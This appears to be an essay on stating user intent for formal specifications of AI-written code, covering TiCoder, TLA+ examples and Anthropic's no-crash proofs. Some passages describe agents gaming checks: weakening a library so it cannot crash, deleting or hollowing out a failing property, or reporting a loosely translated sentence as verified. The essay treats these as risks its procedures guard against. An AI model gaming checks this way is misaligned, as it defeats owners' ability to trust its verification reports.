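Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". A language model will typically write a program that turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], but a user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect [1, 3, 4]. Both readings are reasonable, and neither the request nor the code shows which one the user meant.

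The user can settle the question with a formal statement, and Lahiri distinguishes four kinds, from the cheapest to the most complete:

- A **test** fixes a single case, such as the result [1, 3, 4] for the list above.
- A **code contract** is a condition that the program checks each time it runs.
- A **logical contract**, in a language such as Dafny or Verus, is a condition that a verifier proves for every input.
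- A **domain-specific language** describes one kind of program so completely that a compiler can generate the code. With a system called 3DGen, agents translated the descriptions of 20 standard network formats into such a language, and a compiler turned the results into verified parsers.

Only the user can judge whether a specification is right, so Lahiri argues that tools should get as many correct specifications as possible from each question they ask the user.

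This makes the user the authority, but it doesn't make the user reliable. People misread formulas and overlook what a formula allows, so a good method has to ask for their intent in a form they can handle. Five methods are in use:

| Method | The person supplies | The language model's work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties first | Plain sentences about what must hold | Translates them and writes the model | Practitioners' judgement |
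| Approving examples | A yes or no to concrete cases | Proposes cases and candidate programs | An experiment with 15 people, on short Python functions |
| Specifying in a pair | Knowledge of the system, in answer to an expert's questions | Can draft the text and run the checks | Practitioners' judgement |
| A small model with its simplifications listed | The rules, the questions and a verdict on each simplification | Writes the model and the list | Practitioners' judgement |
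| One property for many programs | A single general property | Writes a proof for each program | Proofs for 123 libraries, but no test of what users understood |

### Sentences before formulas

The simplest method is to write the properties as ordinary sentences and let the language model translate them. The sentences have to be precise, a condition Wayne included when praising Claude's translations in the newsletter Computer Things. The model could still translate "The shop never oversells" as `stock >= 0`. "The number of items sold never exceeds the number received" names the quantities and leaves the model much less to choose.

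The sentences should also mention what may happen at the same time. When Wayne had Claude extend a specification from one process to several, it converted the variables well but did not account for the race conditions this made possible. Current agents probably do better, but the owner can still mention concurrency in a few words, such as "even if two callers confirm at the same moment".

No published experiment seems to compare specifications written with and without a prior statement of intent. The best support for the practice comes from cases in which experts knew what to expect. Huang's team noticed that the agent's draft lacked etags, and the researchers in the Antithesis study reviewed the safety properties by hand.

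One objection to stating intent by hand is that it takes too long. In the first year of a contest to verify Rust's standard library, contributors wrote 725 harnesses (small programs that call the code being checked) for the Rust model checker Kani, and 694 of them came with formal contracts. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*, the number of handwritten contracts barely grew after about October 2025, when they covered only a small fraction of the library's tens of thousands of functions.

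The objection is strong for a library in which every function needs its own contract, but weaker for a service such as the shop, where a few sentences about the whole system cover what the owner cares about most. Lahiri similarly argues that one well-chosen invariant for a module can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions.

### Approving examples

People who find it hard to write a property may still recognise a right or wrong result. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder on this idea. It works in four steps:

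1. From the user's description, a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. The user accepts or rejects the test, and TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer.

A test's score is min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the number of candidates that pass it and *b* is the number that fail. With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3. A test that all five pass scores 0 because it does not distinguish between them.

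This scoring directs the user's attention to where the description is ambiguous, but it does not help when all the candidates share a mistake. Suppose a language model writes five versions of the shop, and none of them replies to a caller who arrives after the sale. Any example about that caller then scores 0, so the owner is never asked about that case.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers. Each did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, the participants had to find the one correct program among five; the other four were faulty programs from GPT-3.5. One assistant only displayed the five programs. Another began by asking whether two tests were right, and the third gave the inputs of the two tests and asked for the outputs.

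| | Programs only | Approve or reject two tests | Supply two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported load, but neither significantly changed the time.

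One task shows why supplying outputs was harder. The function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, and the test used the list [1, 2, 4, 6]. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. TiCoder then discarded the correct program because it did not return 3.

These people had the task in writing in front of them and still got their own intent wrong, so handwritten properties may also be wrong. Approval can miss errors too. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people who accepted a correct 0 might not have caught an incorrect 3. In another task, however, participants rejected two wrong outputs, including one that treated "Hello_world" as all lowercase.

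The experiment was small, with only 15 answers behind each percentage. Six participants worked in industry and nine in academia, although Lahiri describes them as professional developers. Correct answers to the tests also eliminated one or two of the five programs, which made a guess more likely to succeed. Guessing among three programs would still succeed only 33% of the time, so this cannot account for most of the improvement.

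A more important limit is that the researchers answered questions about the tasks so that participants would know exactly what the program should do. The result therefore shows that examples help people recognise what they already want, but not that examples help them work out what they want or that the method works for concurrent systems.

Fakhoury and colleagues also replaced the user with a reference program that always answered correctly. After one answer, GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct for 81.6% of the problems in one set of 427, up from 67.1%. Putting one correct test in the prompt instead gave 78.3%. The language models tested are now old, so current ones probably leave less room for improvement on such short functions.

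For a TLA+ specification, an example is a run. The owner could review a run in which two callers look at the last item and the second is refused, then say whether the shop should behave that way. Nobody appears to have tested this use of runs as examples.

### Specifying with an expert

An expert can ask about cases that both the owner and the language model have missed. Wayne pairs with one of the client's developers to write specifications, according to Helwer's *A supposedly worthwhile contract I'll never do again*. The developer supplies knowledge of the system, and the expert supplies the questions and the notation.

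In Helwer's own contract work, when the client's documents left something open, Helwer often filled the gap with a reasonable guess that differed from what the team had in mind. The mistake then stood until the next meeting, a week or two later. A developer sitting beside the expert could catch the mistake as soon as the line appeared on the screen. A coding agent fills gaps in the same way, and unless it asks, there may be no later meeting where the team would discover the mistake.

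Helwer expects pair work to be harder to sell, since the client has to give up a developer's time as well as pay the expert. A language model can reduce this cost by handling the syntax and configuration files, which leaves the two people free to discuss the system. The only evidence for the method is this second-hand account and Helwer's opinion that it would work.

### A small model with its simplifications listed

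Someone who has no expert at hand can start with a formal model small enough that they can predict its behaviour. One example is a classic puzzle about a can of black and white beans. As long as the can holds at least two beans, a player removes two and puts one back, which is white if the two had the same colour and black otherwise. The questions are whether the can could ever become empty and when the last bean is black.

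A prompt with these rules and the two questions leaves a language model almost nothing to invent. If the can starts with at most three beans of each colour, TLC explores 17 states, 15 of them starting states. A person can also work out the answers. Each move needs two beans and leaves one fewer in the can, so the can never becomes empty. A move either changes the number of black beans by two or leaves it the same, so the last bean is black only if the can started with an odd number of black beans, and it is always black in that case. If TLC's results differed from these answers, either the specification or the person's reasoning would be wrong.

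Real systems don't come with complete rules, and every model of one leaves something out. The prompt should therefore make the language model list its simplifications in ordinary language. For the repaired shop, the list might read:

- The shop starts with one item and gets no deliveries.
- Everyone in the model has asked for the item, and nobody leaves.
- The shop compares the stock and writes the new value in a single step.
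- The model has no payments, and the database never fails.

The owner can object to the second line without knowing any TLA+, and a programmer can object to the third. But the list will miss any omission the language model did not identify as a simplification. Huang's agent could hardly have listed the etags, because it had not yet found them in the code. Nobody seems to have measured how complete such lists are.

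### One property for 123 libraries

A person can also review one general property and apply it to many programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem did this for 123 open-source libraries. Their property was essentially that the program never crashes.

They did not write a specification for each library. They started from fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library random data in the hope of making it crash. The libraries' developers already maintained these for OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests continuously. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

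1. A pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes.
2. It generates a theorem stating that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically of about 600,000 lines, and the proof assistant Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem for Claude to prove.

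The intent therefore came from two groups. The researchers decided that programs should not crash, and the developers had decided, for testing, which functions to call and in what order. Neither group wrote down what a particular library should do, though some developers had included further checks, such as that decompressing compressed data restores the original. The proof covers those checks too.

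Claude cannot weaken the theorem, because a program generates it. But Claude could still change the library to do so little that it cannot crash, so the researchers penalised repairs during the work and audited them afterwards.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem applies only to 239 harnesses and to programs that run in a single thread, with a fixed memory budget, on a simplified model of Linux. It does not cover race conditions between threads, the usual subject of TLA+ specifications.

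The theorem also doesn't cover any use of a library that differs from the harness. Lim and colleagues constructed an example with three functions that open a piece of data, read from it and close it. The read function has a bug that limits each request to the total size of the data instead of what remains. If a caller reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so the theorem is true despite the bug.

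Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries to see how much real harnesses leave out. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

Lim and colleagues propose a rival method, in which agents derive the legal orders of function calls from the code and documentation and write harnesses that cover all of them. These harnesses call 89.3% of the functions, and testing with them has exposed new bugs, but nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems. The researchers reviewed each harness by hand. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would have been too large to review properly.

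A general property misses errors specific to one program. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The double sale is a logic bug. Both callers get a confirmation and nothing crashes, so a proof that the shop never crashes would still be valid.

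### The shop as a procedure

The owner can combine several of these methods. The first step is to write three sentences:

1. The shop never sells more items than it has received.
2. Everyone who asks for the item gets an answer.
3. The shop refuses a caller only when the item has gone.

Second, the owner predicts what should happen in a few named scenarios and keeps the predictions out of the prompt, because an agent that has read them could fit its model to them. Agreement would then mean as little as it did when Maji's two language models shared a list of facts.

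In the third step, the language model receives the sentences and the code. Suppose it produces the repaired shop, including the step that refuses a caller whose stock count is out of date, and translates the sentences like this:

```
NeverOversold == sold <= 1
AllAnswered   == \A c \in Callers :
                   <>(phase[c] \in {"done", "refused"})
FairRefusal   == (\E c \in Callers : phase[c] = "refused")
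                   => stock = 0
```

The fourth step is to compare the predictions with the results:

| Scenario | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both look, then A confirms first | A buys, B gets a refusal | As predicted |
| B asks after A has bought | B gets a refusal | B never gets an answer |
| A looks and leaves, then B asks | B buys | The model has no step for leaving |

The second scenario exposes a fault that `Answered` missed and `AllAnswered` catches. TLC reports a run in which A reads and confirms, after which nothing more happens, because `Read` requires an item in stock. The shop needs another step:

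```
TurnAway(c) == /\ phase[c] = "new"
               /\ stock = 0
               /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![c] = "refused"]
               /\ UNCHANGED <<stock, sold, seen>>
```

With this step, the shop has 12 reachable states for two callers, and all three formulas hold. For the third scenario, the owner has to decide whether to ask for a step in which a caller leaves or keep "nobody leaves" on the list of simplifications.

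The last step is for the owner to lock the properties by storing the sentences, the formulas and the TLC configuration where the agent can read but not change them. To request a change to a formula, the agent has to show the sentence, the old and new versions of the formula, and the run that prompted the request.

Suppose an agent adds a delivery step that raises both the stock and a new variable, `received`, which starts at 1. `NeverOversold` then has to become `sold <= received`. The owner can approve this change easily because the new formula matches the first sentence better than the old one did.

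TLC then reports that `FairRefusal` is false. A reads a stock of 1, a delivery raises the stock to 2, and the shop refuses A because the two numbers differ. The sentence and the formula are both right, but the design is wrong. The shop should let A read the stock again as long as something is in stock.

After that repair, `FairRefusal` fails again. A buys the only item, the shop turns B away, and a delivery then raises the stock to 1. The shop has done nothing wrong this time. The sentence is about the moment of refusal, but the formula requires the stock to stay at 0 forever afterwards. A formula about single steps corrects this:

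```
FairRefusal == [][\A c \in Callers :
                    (phase[c] # "refused" /\ phase'[c] = "refused")
                      => stock = 0]_vars
```

The formula `FairRefusal` failed twice, first because the design was wrong and then because the translation was wrong. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing the formula with the owner's sentence. An agent allowed to edit the properties might have deleted `FairRefusal` after the first failure, and the shop would then have kept refusing callers with two items on the shelf.

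Locking a formula's text doesn't lock its meaning. If an agent removes the line in `Confirm` that raises `sold`, the formula `sold <= received` stays the same but can no longer fail. The owner therefore also needs to know about changes to any step that sets a variable the properties use. A mutation test can help detect such changes. Lahiri lists changes to existing software among the open problems, because the new intent has to fit the old specifications. No published experiment appears to have tested locking or the procedure as a whole.

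### Intent that arrives late

Under this procedure, owners must state what they want at the start, and often they don't know. Helwer's clients often had not considered an unusual case until it came up in a meeting. Helwer recalls a talk in which Ankush Desai, who developed the specification language P, made the same point as Lamport, that Amazon's engineers benefited mainly from having to think deeply about their systems. On this view, people form much of their intent while they specify the system, so they cannot supply all of it beforehand.

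This is a good argument against treating the first statement as complete, but a weaker one against writing it at all. The shop's owner probably hadn't considered a caller who looks and leaves until they tried to predict an outcome. If even the scenarios are hard to imagine, the owner can first have an agent build a rough version, which now takes hours instead of weeks, then use it to collect questions before writing the sentences.

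Another risk of late discovery is that the owner will adopt whatever the model does as the intended behavior. Someone who learns that B never gets an answer may decide that this was acceptable all along. Sometimes that is the right decision, as it was when MongoDB chose to report entries as committed before they were on disk. A written prediction at least makes the change of mind visible, and the owner can record a reason for it before the agent changes a formula.

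Handwritten properties can also be wrong. To express the second reading of "remove duplicates", Lahiri gives a contract that requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input to be in the result. For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this contract accepts [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate.

The shop's three sentences have a gap too, because the owner forgot to say that an item leaves the stock only when somebody buys it. Suppose a fault in `Read` sets the stock to 0 whenever a caller looks at the item. The shop then refuses both callers and sells nothing, yet `NeverOversold`, `AllAnswered` and `FairRefusal` all hold. A mutation test could reveal the missing sentence, which corresponds to `Conserved`.

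If the owner writes a false statement about the shop, it does less damage than a missing one, because TLC will usually report a violation and somebody will look into it. No step in the procedure reveals a requirement that both the owner and the language model forgot.

### Intentions that TLA+ cannot express

Some sentences are clear and correct but have no direct translation into TLA+. A TLA+ property has to hold of every behaviour taken by itself, and Wayne describes several kinds of requirement that don't fit this form. For the shop, they might look like this:

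| Sentence | Why it does not fit | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| A caller can buy the item. | One successful run is enough to make it true. | Assert that no sale ever happens and expect a violation. |
| If A and B swap places, they also swap results. | It compares two runs. | Put two copies of the shop in one model and compare them. |
| 95% of callers get an answer within a second. | It involves a proportion and real time. | Measure the real shop. |
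| Cancelling a purchase restores the previous stock. | It spans more than one step. | Store earlier states in an extra variable. |

Wayne uses the term "hyperproperties" for requirements that compare runs, which include many security properties. In one of Wayne's examples, a phone's energy-saving mode must never use more power than its normal mode for the same actions. A single run cannot violate this requirement, because a violation consists of two runs that differ only in the mode.

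The workarounds have limits. Computer Things' *What TLA+ Can't Check* (2023) warns against combining two reachability checks in one invariant. If an author asserts that neither a sale nor a refusal ever happens, TLC stops at the first sale and the author learns nothing about refusals, so each check needs its own invariant and run. Showing that a sale is possible from every starting state is harder than either check. For such cases, Wayne wrote the whole state space to disk and examined it with graph-analysis software.

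A language model may translate one of these sentences into the nearest property that TLA+ can express. "95% of callers get an answer within a second" could become `AllAnswered`, which only requires the shop to answer eventually, even if it takes a year. TLC would report no error, and the agent's summary might list the sentence as verified. The owner should require the language model to mark any sentence it could not translate exactly, and should keep those sentences on a separate list with another way to check each one.

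Some statements of intent can't be checked by any formal method. Wayne gives the example of an app that recognises birds, because nobody can write the human notion of a bird as a formula. If the owner wants refusals to be polite, somebody has to read them to judge whether they are.
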